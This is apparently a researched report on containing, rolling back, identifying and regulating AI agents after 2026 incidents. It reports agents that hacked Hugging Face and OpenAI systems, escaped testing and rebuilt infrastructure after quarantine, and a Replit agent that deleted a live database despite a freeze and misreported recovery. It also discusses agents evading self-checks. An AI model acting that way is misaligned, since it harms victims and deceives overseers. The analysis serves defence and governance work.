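Cutting the network connection ended the agents' activity at Hugging Face but left them running at OpenAI, where they attacked the company's own systems until 19 July. They had also used accounts on four other online services, one to relay traffic and another to store data. A victim can usually cut only its own connections, so the other services remain available to the agent until their operators learn of the problem.

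Quarantine has a similar limit. When OpenAI rebuilt its internal service on 5 and 6 July, it also erased the message board, but the agents had set up another by 8 July. Quarantine also disrupts legitimate users. After the July incident, OpenAI removed the service from its research environment and at first blocked all outbound network access for the workloads there. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

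Responders therefore have to combine these measures, and the order matters. If they end an agent's process before saving its records, they may lose the information they need to find its other accounts. If they revoke its credentials one at a time, the agent can use the remaining ones to obtain more. Before rebuilding the service in July, OpenAI preserved its storage, which later helped investigators reconstruct what the agents had done.

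### Rollback and its limits

Stopping an agent prevents further harm but does not undo the damage it has already done. Rollback, which returns a system to a state saved before the damage, can restore a file, a database or a whole machine, provided the agent could not alter the saved copy.

Slow detection makes rollback less useful. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and discovers an intrusion after 60, every backup may contain the damage, including any account the agent created for later use. Rollback also discards legitimate changes. A shop that restores last night's database loses today's orders unless it kept a separate record of them.

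The best-known case in a deployed product involved Replit, a company whose agent builds and runs software for its users. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback could not recover the data, but he tried one anyway and recovered it.

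Lemkin's instruction to freeze changes was only a rule in the prompt, and the agent could break it because it had access to the live database. Its false report about recovery might have done lasting damage if he had believed it. An operator should test the backup instead of asking the agent whether one exists. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was automatically separating development databases from production ones. If an agent can delete only a development copy, people have much more time to notice its mistakes.

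Rollback cannot undo effects that have left the system. The email assistant's user could restore a deleted contact list, but could not undo the disclosure of a medical record to a stranger. A bank may be able to reverse a transfer with an opposite payment, but only if the recipient still has the money or the bank absorbs the loss.

Hugging Face's recovery had the same limit. The company rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, which restored its control over them. But the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and accessed five datasets containing solutions to security exercises. Rebuilding the machines can't make that material secret again, though Hugging Face could reduce the harm by changing any passwords or keys in it.

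### Building incident response into the agent

People are slow to respond, so *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) builds the response into the agent's working loop. After each tool call, AIR checks whether the action caused an incident. If so, the agent tries to repair the damage and then abandons its original task. AIR also has the agent write a new rule to block similar plans in future.

Developers write AIR's rules in a format close to AgentSpec's, but in plain language. One example rule applies whenever the agent runs code. The agent itself judges whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder, based on its recent actions and the current state of its environment. If so, it must delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files remain exposed there.

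Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with OpenAI's GPT-5 in three settings: writing code, controlling a simulated household robot and using a web browser. Adding up their results by category gives these totals:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 |
| Household robot | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Browser | 47 | 44 | 43 |

The code agent's 122 repairs cover every incident in the seven categories where Xiao and colleagues considered repair possible. They attempted no repairs in the other 18 categories, which account for 445 of the 567 incidents, or 78%. Some of these incidents were plainly irreversible, such as posting sensitive files online. Others were mistakes in code that somebody could presumably still correct, so 78% probably overstates how much of the damage was permanent. In these 18 categories, AIR mainly contributed the new rule against repeating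 the incident.

AIR was far quicker than the human responders in July. Checking and repairing took an average of about 17 seconds for the code agent, 31 seconds for the robot and 38 seconds for the browser agent. The agent cannot take its next step until the check is complete, so it cannot do more damage in the meantime. Other people can still act during the check, however, and 17 seconds may be long enough for someone to download a leaked file.

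The checks also made safe tasks take 44% longer for the robot and 40% longer for the browser agent. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35, so the browser result is weak evidence of how AIR would behave with a more capable agent.

When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead of people, detection for the code agent fell to about 85%. Some of the repairs GPT-5 proposed were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file with no backup. Xiao and colleagues recommend that people check generated rules before using them.

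AIR's main weakness is that the agent judges its own conduct and repairs any damage itself. Like ProbGuard's warnings, this suits an agent that breaks a rule by mistake, but not one that does so deliberately or is under an attacker's control. Xiao and colleagues suggest passing cases to a person or another checker when the agent reports low confidence, but an agent hiding an incident could report high confidence. A separate monitor with its own power to revoke credentials and restore backups could judge the agent's conduct instead. The agent could then help with the repair without deciding whether it was needed.

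## Identifying agents and refusing them access

Websites, banks and other agents can decide whether to deal with an unfamiliar agent, even though they cannot read its reasoning, put a gate around it or end its process. To decide sensibly, they need to know who is behind the agent and what it has permission to do.

### Three functions of agent infrastructure

Chan and colleagues use the term agent infrastructure for the outside systems that shape how agents deal with others. They divide these systems by function into attribution, interaction and response.

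Attribution connects an agent's actions to information about the agent. Identity binding links the agent to a person or company that can be held legally responsible for it. Certification attaches verified claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent and can carry both kinds of information. Existing logins provide some attribution. For example, the token that gives an assistant access to a bank account shows whose account it is, but not whether the assistant has caused trouble at another bank.

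Interaction covers the rules and channels through which agents deal with others. For example, a shop can open an agent channel, a separate entrance with its own rules. If malicious instructions are spreading from agent to agent, the shop can close that channel and keep serving people. It can encourage agents to use the channel by making it faster than the ordinary site. Interaction also includes gates, escrow payments and protocols for messages between agents.

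Response means detecting and remedying harm through incident reports and rollbacks. Reports are most useful for agents that deployers run on their own machines, where no developer or hosting company can watch them. Rollbacks can make deployers careless, because a deployer has less reason to supervise its agent if, for example, a bank reverses every mistaken transfer. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest tying reversals to insurance with premiums and deductibles.

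Responding to an incident depends on identifying the agent involved, because a report about an anonymous agent gives investigators little to follow. An agent ID is useless until websites and banks recognise it, whereas a deployer can benefit from a rollback tool that nobody else uses.

### A registry for agents

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an ID system that came out of a workshop in August 2026, with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. It would work in five steps:

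1. The agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to its principal, the person or company legally responsible for it.
2. The agent receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. "Pseudonymous" means that the identifier does not reveal the principal. "Pairwise" means that the agent has a different one for each relationship, so two shops cannot match their records. The identifier works like a license plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the registry trace the owner.
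3. The registry also holds an agent profile. This lists the models the agent runs on, the evaluations they have undergone, the agent's supplier and principal, what the agent may do and who approved it.
4. Anyone dealing with the agent decides how much to check. A shop might ask for nothing, confirm only that an identifier exists, or query particular items in the profile.
5. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive data in escrow. If the agent causes harm, it discloses the data only through due process of law.

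Suppose the user of the email and payments assistant registers it, with the $500 daily cap in its profile. When the assistant buys a $15 book, the shop checks nothing. When it sends $400 to a builder, the bank queries the registry to check that the identifier is valid and how much the assistant may send. The bank compares the cap with its own record of the day's transfers and approves the payment. That afternoon the assistant tries to send the builder another $250, and the bank refuses because the day's total would exceed the cap. If the user revokes the assistant's access, the registry updates the profile, and the bank refuses all the assistant's transfers from its next query onwards. A bank that queried the registry only once a day could keep approving transfers until the next morning.

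The system is less effective at enforcing the rule on personal data. If the assistant emails a friend's medical details to a stranger, no step in the proposal blocks the email. The friend could use the courts to find out who is responsible, but only after the leak.

Separate identifiers also make it harder for two banks to enforce a shared cap, because they cannot match their records. The registry could keep a joint total, but it would then hold a central record of the user's payments, which the pseudonyms are meant to prevent.

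### Who refuses agents now

Websites have long asked automated visitors to follow rules in a file called robots.txt, but visitors can ignore them. Visitors also send a name, such as ChatGPT-User, with each request, but any program can send the same name. Signatures are harder to fake. Under Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator registers a public key and signs each request with the matching private key, and the website checks the signature. Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for websites, uses this method for what it calls signed agents. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* distinguishes signed agents, which act for many users, from ordinary bots, which work for the company that owns them.

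Cloudflare is also one of the main enforcers. According to Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*, more than 20% of web domains sit behind its network. It blocks unverified bots by default. Since 15 September 2026, new domains have also blocked agents, even verified ones, by default on pages that show advertisements, though the website's owner can change this. To become verified, an operator has to represent its bot honestly and not abuse the access it gets. An operator that loses this status loses it across the whole network, which gives it a reason to follow these rules.

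In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how often websites refuse agents access. They visited each page as a Chrome browser and as a declared agent within a minute or two, from the same network, changing only the name the program announced. They repeated the Chrome visits to measure how much each page varied on its own. On the 10,000 most popular sites, a program calling itself ChatGPT-User received the same page as the browser 74% of the time, an altered page 5% of the time and a refusal 21% of the time. By comparison, 5.7% of sites refused a program with an unknown bot's name, and 0.5% refused one calling itself Firefox.

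Chen and colleagues trace the refusals to a few intermediaries. In 88% of cases where a site refused an agent that fetches pages for users, the site's robots.txt file did not declare the refusal, so some site owners may not know that they are turning agents away.

Because the name alone triggered these refusals, an agent that identified itself honestly received fewer pages than it would have by posing as a browser. Verification restored most of the lost access. Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's own page-fetching service request a sample of pages, using one of the company's published network addresses, and it received 77% of those that websites had refused to their imitation of it. These programs only read pages, so the results do not show how often websites refuse agents that log in and buy things.

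*Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports figures from the security company HUMAN Security showing that agents that carry out tasks in a browser made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, compared with 68% for crawlers collecting training data. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 Cloudflare report that requests from agents had increased by more than 1,700%. These figures measure traffic, not how many agents carry a signature or an ID. *FP-Agent* (2026) points out that some browsing agents do not identify themselves, and that voluntary schemes such as Web Bot Auth are ineffective against them.

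### Payment limits and account freezes

A bank is better placed than most websites to demand an ID, because the law already requires it to know its customers. Hadfield and colleagues say that existing and proposed standards support narrow, revocable authority and payments backed by proof of the user's intent. With such a standard, the assistant's user might sign a statement allowing it to pay a named plumber up to $200 by Friday. The assistant would attach the statement to the payment, and the payment firm would check the signature, recipient and amount, and whether the user had since withdrawn permission. A fraudulent email could not then redirect the money to a stranger, but it could still persuade the assistant to pay the plumber $200 for an $80 job. A user who signed for "whatever the house needs" would have little protection.

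These checks apply to one transaction at a time. Hadfield and colleagues are also concerned about agents that accumulate money, either on a malicious deployer's instructions or, in the future, for their own ends. They argue that the new payment protocols mostly standardise how agents transact and leave this problem unsolved. Governments or payment firms could require agents to pass compliance checks before they transact, restrict the kinds of transactions they may make, and agree on procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents.

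A bank can freeze an account while people investigate, but it first needs evidence connecting the account to the agent. An agent ID could supply that evidence quickly. A mistaken freeze can do serious harm, such as stopping a company's payroll, so account holders would also need a fast way to appeal.

Strict rules may push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which Hadfield and colleagues consider especially dangerous because they have no identity checks, little oversight and no way to reverse a payment. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly instructs them to use it. This would help with ordinary agents, but it relies on training, which has already failed in a rogue agent. A deployer running an open-weight model could also train the refusal away. Sellers could offer stronger protection. Hadfield and colleagues propose that agents provide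 more information before they rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials, and a seller can require this for payments in any currency.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main legal fight over refusing agents concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its agent, the Assistant, can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to PPC Land, Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. In an October letter on Amazon's behalf, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of persistently refusing "to operate transparently". Amazon sued on 4 November under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

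Amazon argued that the Assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself and without Amazon's permission. It relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a court held a company liable for accessing Facebook's systems after Facebook had objected. Perplexity replied that its users were the ones accessing Amazon. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Perplexity compared the Assistant to the Safari browser filling in a shopper's address and payment details. Amazon answered that an agent does far more than a browser that passively displays pages.

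The companies are also competitors. Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). PPC Land notes that Amazon's Buy for Me tool uses an agent to buy from other retailers' websites, often without the retailers' knowledge.

In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The court found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, whatever its customers had permitted. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order before it took effect.

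On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (Cooley, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning, which depends on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer, which communicates with Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers and that the Assistant is a tool. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), they also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its claim that the Assistant might not choose the best price.

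Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August decision, but the court left it in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. This latest ruling does not end the lawsuit, which has gone back to the district court. The August decision covers only the two computer-crime laws, and Cooley notes that the result could differ for an agent that has more autonomy or whose developer's servers contact the website directly.

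The ruling does not oblige Amazon to admit agents, and the court says in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, the evening before. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse cannot see users' passwords. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

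Amazon's case for making agents identify themselves seems stronger than its case for banning them. A shop that knows an agent placed an order can investigate fraud and mistakes more easily, whereas a ban also protects the shop's own AI tools from competition. But an agent that identifies itself is easier to ban, which gives companies like Perplexity a reason not to identify theirs. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, argues that website owners need the power to refuse hostile traffic but will claim more of it than they need. He adds that if they use contracts to keep agents out, people may face legal risk for using a tool without first checking each site's terms.

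### An ID does not vouch for behaviour

An ID shows who is responsible for an agent but is little help in predicting what the agent will do. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an ID on their requests could have let Hugging Face know about a week sooner whom to call, but it would not have made the agents behave better. The agents were also using stolen credentials and had no reason to show an ID.

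Certification is meant to fill this gap, but a certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe (later TrustArc), which certified websites' privacy practices but often skipped checks it claimed to make. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Chan and colleagues propose supervising certifiers and making them disclose their methods. They also say that certificates should cover only what people can feasibly know about an agent. For example, a certifier might be able to certify that an employee approves every payment over $100, but not that the agent will never break a rule.

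A deployer can run a thousand copies of an agent, change some of them and merge others, so a good record for one copy may be weak evidence of how another will behave. Hadfield and colleagues want IDs to record each agent's ancestry and permissions, and to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Responsibility is easier to track than identity, because all the copies can be traced to one principal. But if a shop bans an agent and the deployer registers a new one, the shop sees an unfamiliar identifier. The registry would have to tell the shop that both agents have the same principal, which it could do without naming the principal.

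Anyone who steals an agent's credentials can pass as the agent. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that an ordinary scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity, so a valid signature does not prove that an AI model is making the request. Expiry dates and revocation limit the damage once somebody notices the theft. Neither helps if an attacker has hijacked the agent through text it read, because the agent then presents its own valid credentials. For large payments, a bank therefore needs to check the transaction as well as the agent's identity, for instance by asking the user to confirm the payment.

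Registries also threaten privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and that leaked records of an agent's activity could help attackers choose valuable targets. People may also have to prove they are not agents. Hadfield and colleagues reply that identity checks would be optional, so a shop could skip them, and that separate identifiers and escrow could keep names hidden unless an agent caused harm. These measures would prevent much routine tracking, but a breach of the registry or the escrow could still expose many people at once. Lee and Becker concede that Cloudflare's own approach may work only for "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

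### Public and private infrastructure

Hadfield and colleagues think their registry could start without new legislation or a new government body. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan argues more broadly for leaving most of the work to companies. Customers want agents they can control, so developers have reason to build spending limits and undo functions. Website owners want to keep out spam while admitting paying customers, so they have reason to build ways of telling agents apart. Governments may lack the skill to build such systems, and people who fear surveillance may avoid a state-run registry.

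Chan finds only one task that clearly needs a government, which is giving agents' counterparties a way to verify official IDs. For most other problems, he recommends monitoring first and regulating if evidence of failure appears.

The case for doing more is strongest when agents endanger people other than their buyers. If many companies use the same agent, one malicious web page could hijack every copy, but few buyers choose an agent by the risk it poses to others. Chan suggests shared monitoring and "circuit breakers" that could suspend agents in an emergency, as stock exchanges suspend trading. Waiting for clear evidence of the risk could mean acting only after a disaster. Chan notes that US regulators standardised circuit breakers for trading only after the 1987 crash.

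Private enforcers may also favour some agents over others. Amazon runs its own shopping agent and decides which others may enter its store. According to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*, Cloudflare's defaults reward companies such as OpenAI that use separate crawlers for search and training, and penalise Google, Apple and Microsoft, which combine them. That may be a reasonable way to encourage transparency, but a company could use the same power to serve its commercial interests. Chan recommends that consumer protection agencies test for such favouritism.

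Even a privately run registry would need the state for its final step, because the escrow holder discloses the principal only when a legal authority orders it through legal process. If the holder is in a country whose courts will not cooperate, an injured person could have a valid identifier and still not know whom to sue.

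## What law and regulators can compel

The law acts on the people and companies behind an AI agent because a court cannot punish the agent itself. The law can make them pay for the harm the agent does, which gives them a reason to take precautions, or order them to stop an activity.

### How liability is meant to work

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and lowers the probability of a harm *H* by *d*. Society as a whole gains from the precaution when *C* < *dH*. A company that always paid for the whole harm would face the same calculation. In practice it pays only if the victims trace the harm to it and win in court, which happens with some probability *q*, and it cannot pay more than its assets *A*. A company that cares only about its own money will therefore buy the precaution when

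*C* < *d* × *q* × min(*H*, *A*).

Suppose a start-up with $10 million in assets sells payment agents. A better gate would cost it $200,000 a year and cut the annual chance of a $1 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. The gate would reduce total expected losses by $5 million a year, but it would save the start-up at most $50,000 of that, because the company would be bankrupt after losing the first $10 million. The start-up therefore does without the gate.

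Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it would owe. Raising those damages would not change its decision. Compulsory insurance might, because an insurer with more to lose could require the gate, but some harms would exceed what insurers can pay too.

Higher damages can help when deployers are hard to trace. If victims find the responsible company one time in four, fourfold damages restore its incentive to prevent harm, provided it can pay them. No multiple deters a deployer who expects never to be found, such as someone running an open-weight model under a false name. Agent IDs are meant to make such deployers easier to trace.

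Compensation also cannot undo some harms, such as the leak of a medical record. The threat of a large payment may still encourage care, but the law has to intervene before the worst harms occur.

### Kolt's doubts about the usual remedies

Hiring someone to act on one's behalf is risky because that person may know more than the employer and want something different. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues that the three usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may each fail when the agent is an AI system.

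Incentives such as sales commissions work on people because people want money, but an AI agent does not care about money by default. A developer could try to make it care, but the agent would then have interests of its own that might conflict with its user's. Kolt adds that incentives address motivation, whereas AI agents often fail because they lack competence, as when a customer service agent gives wrong information in an unfamiliar situation. That distinction does not fit all the incidents of 2026, because the agents that worked around restrictions were competent and had nothing obvious to gain for themselves.

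Monitoring is never complete even with people, because employers often hire someone for skills the employers themselves lack and so cannot fully check the work. AI agents are harder to monitor because they work faster than people can follow and act in ways people do not expect. Other AI systems could keep up, but Kolt warns that they have the same weaknesses as the agents they monitor and that people may rely on them too much. He also objects that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them, but this objection does not apply to gates.

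A human agent who breaks the rules risks dismissal, legal penalties or a damaged reputation. Switching off an AI agent may be expensive if a business depends on it, and difficult if the agent resists. Fines and prison do not deter software that values neither money nor freedom. Teaching it to value freedom could give it a reason to resist being switched off.

These arguments make a convincing case against punishing the agent, but a much weaker case that punishing its developer or deployer would fail. Kolt himself wants people and companies to be liable.

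### Deciding who pays

Several parties usually contribute to what an agent does, including the model's developer, the company that built the product and the user. Agency law governs people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. The principal's liability depends partly on how much control it has over them. Kolt points out that applying this rule naively to AI would reward deployers for supervising their agents less. He would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

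Suppose the email and payments assistant sends medical details about the user's friend to a stranger. The developer could have tested the model for such leaks and can probably afford compensation. The user could have blocked the assistant's access to the friend's messages, but may not have known this was necessary. Under Kolt's test, the developer would probably bear more of the cost. The test would be harder to apply if the user had switched off a safeguard.

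The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law, also makes principals liable for negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI. But negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and he questions whether that limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because a company can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the exact steps. After the summer of 2026, for example, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a hacking agent leaving its test environment.

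Another problem is that the law holds specialists to a higher standard of care than generalists, so an agent built for medical work might have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant doing the same work. Kolt fears that large developers would then leave specialised agents to smaller companies with less money to spend on safety.

### What existing law already covers

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, agree that penalties do not discipline software. They use agency law only as an analogy to identify what can go wrong, and then look for technical remedies. They think Kolt concludes too much from the failure of remedies designed for people, because software can be controlled in ways that people cannot. An employee with a duty to report something may keep quiet, but a programmer can make software report it, with little room to do otherwise.

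Card companies and online marketplaces already protect buyers from sellers who never deliver, and marketplaces can remove dishonest sellers. An agent told to buy blueberries for at most $4 a pint also needs the shop to accept its order. The shop can use its API, the interface through which other programs place orders, to reject an order that lacks the right information or credentials.

Courts can hold companies to what their software tells people. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline refused to honour it and suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this defence in 2024. Desai and Riedl warn that treating software as a legal person could let companies avoid liability in this way.

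This account works best where the seller controls every means of access. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials, and Perplexity's Comet shopped through the ordinary Amazon site over Amazon's objections. Agency law also leaves a gap when an agent exceeds its authority. A person buying on someone else's behalf who does so may have to pay the seller personally. Software cannot pay, so the user, the seller or the developer must bear the loss, and the analogy with human agents does not settle which.

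Desai and Riedl also accuse Kolt of inconsistency for proposing technical monitoring after arguing that AI agents are hard to monitor. Part of this disagreement comes from not distinguishing between collecting records and using them. Software can record nearly everything an agent does, as Kolt accepts, but Anthropic held the records of its January incident for more than six months before anyone discovered what they contained. A law that requires logs but sets no deadline for reading them would not have exposed that incident sooner.

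### What each power can stop, and how fast

Liability influences companies mainly through what they expect to pay later. Regulators and courts can also issue orders. Five proceedings in 2026 differed greatly in reach and speed.

| Power | What it can stop | Speed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | A model's availability in the EU | Months | Assessing companies' replies, with no formal investigation of the summer's incidents |
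| US Commerce Department, under export law | Access to a model that its developer serves | Hours | Anthropic's two models available again since 1 July |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Months or years | Gathering documents and testimony |
| Nonprofits' suit in San Francisco | Development of the most advanced models, if a court agrees | Probably years, unless a court grants an interim order | Filed on 12 November |
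| California's regulation of driverless cars | Where a company's cars may drive | Quick once the state decides | Waymo barred from freeways on 11 November |

### The European Commission and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers to demand information, examine models, require corrective measures and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also withdraw a model from the EU market, according to RANE's *Brussels to Gain Enforcement Powers Over Most Capable AI Models* (2026).

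The power to demand access matters because cooperation had been inconsistent. The Next Web reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos. It also reports that the unit evaluating such models has 36 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

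The Commission had made its first reported use of the powers by early September (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

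By 6 December, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the European Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that day that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

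The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, because they happened during testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers conclude that it does not apply. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

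The Act's wording partly supports both sides. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that may arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The European Commission also expects developers to notify it once they know they are developing such a model, so some duties clearly begin before release. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and an agent that escaped by accident does not fit that definition well.

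Henna Virkkunen stressed in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. If the exclusion covers everything that happens during those evaluations, the law would have the odd result of requiring dangerous tests without regulating how safely companies run them. The Commission's case seems weakest for a model that never reaches the market, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. An order to withdraw that model from sale would have had no effect, because it was never on the market.

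### The order that removed two models within hours

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

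The government has not published the legal basis for this order. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Under these rules, the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security describes the letter as an established tool but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

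How well export law fits AI models depends on what the government claims to control. The weights, the numbers that make up a model, are the easiest to treat as technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model. Instructions for a cyberattack might also count as controlled technology, but according to a Harvard Law Review essay, the department itself has held that potential access to outputs that do not yet exist is not a release. Control over all remote use is the hardest to justify. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it.

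The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, claimed that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. An order that takes effect before anyone has tested such claims can prevent harm if the government is right, but it causes the same disruption even if the government is wrong. Companies whose agents ran on Fable 5 lost them that evening through no fault of their own.

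About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed named partners and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI that expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's actions since April nonetheless amount to a licensing system. The administration has not published the framework it uses to review advanced models, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Developers cannot take precautions to meet a standard they have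 not seen, so the secrecy weakens one of the main benefits of having a rule.

The order worked quickly because one company served both models from systems it controlled. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls must then target other chokepoints. The order's wording let Anthropic's American employees keep running both models internally, where most of the incidents of 2026 began.

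### The Federal Trade Commission and the San Francisco suit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

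A subpoena can force a company to reveal what it knew and when, but it does not stop an agent. The FTC could use the answers to build a case that the company's practices were deceptive or unfair. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers, for example by advertising safeguards the company did not use. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The owner of a hacked website could hardly have avoided the injury, but the FTC would still have to show that the harm was substantial and that the law protects victims who were never the company's customers. If the FTC won or settled, it could require changes for years afterwards. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and affect how it designs its models.

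Claims Journal reported in November that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

Such an injunction would cover the internal research that the European market rules may not, but it is the least likely of the five measures to take effect soon. Under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, which is difficult to show for a disaster that has not happened. The state's supreme court has accepted that an organisation can qualify by spending resources to counter a harmful practice, so the nonprofits may meet this requirement. They would then have to persuade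 a judge to halt an industry because of a predicted harm. The leaders' warnings help show that the companies foresaw the danger, but they do not establish that continuing the work is unlawful.

### Waymo and the freeways

California took a narrower approach with Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and barred the company's cars from freeways on 11 November. Fortune reported that several cars had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries had resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

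California could do this because driverless cars need the state's permission to use public roads. The state already knew who was responsible for the cars, and it did not have to wait for an injury or win a lawsuit first. Waymo also controls its whole fleet, so one change to its software could keep every car off the freeways.

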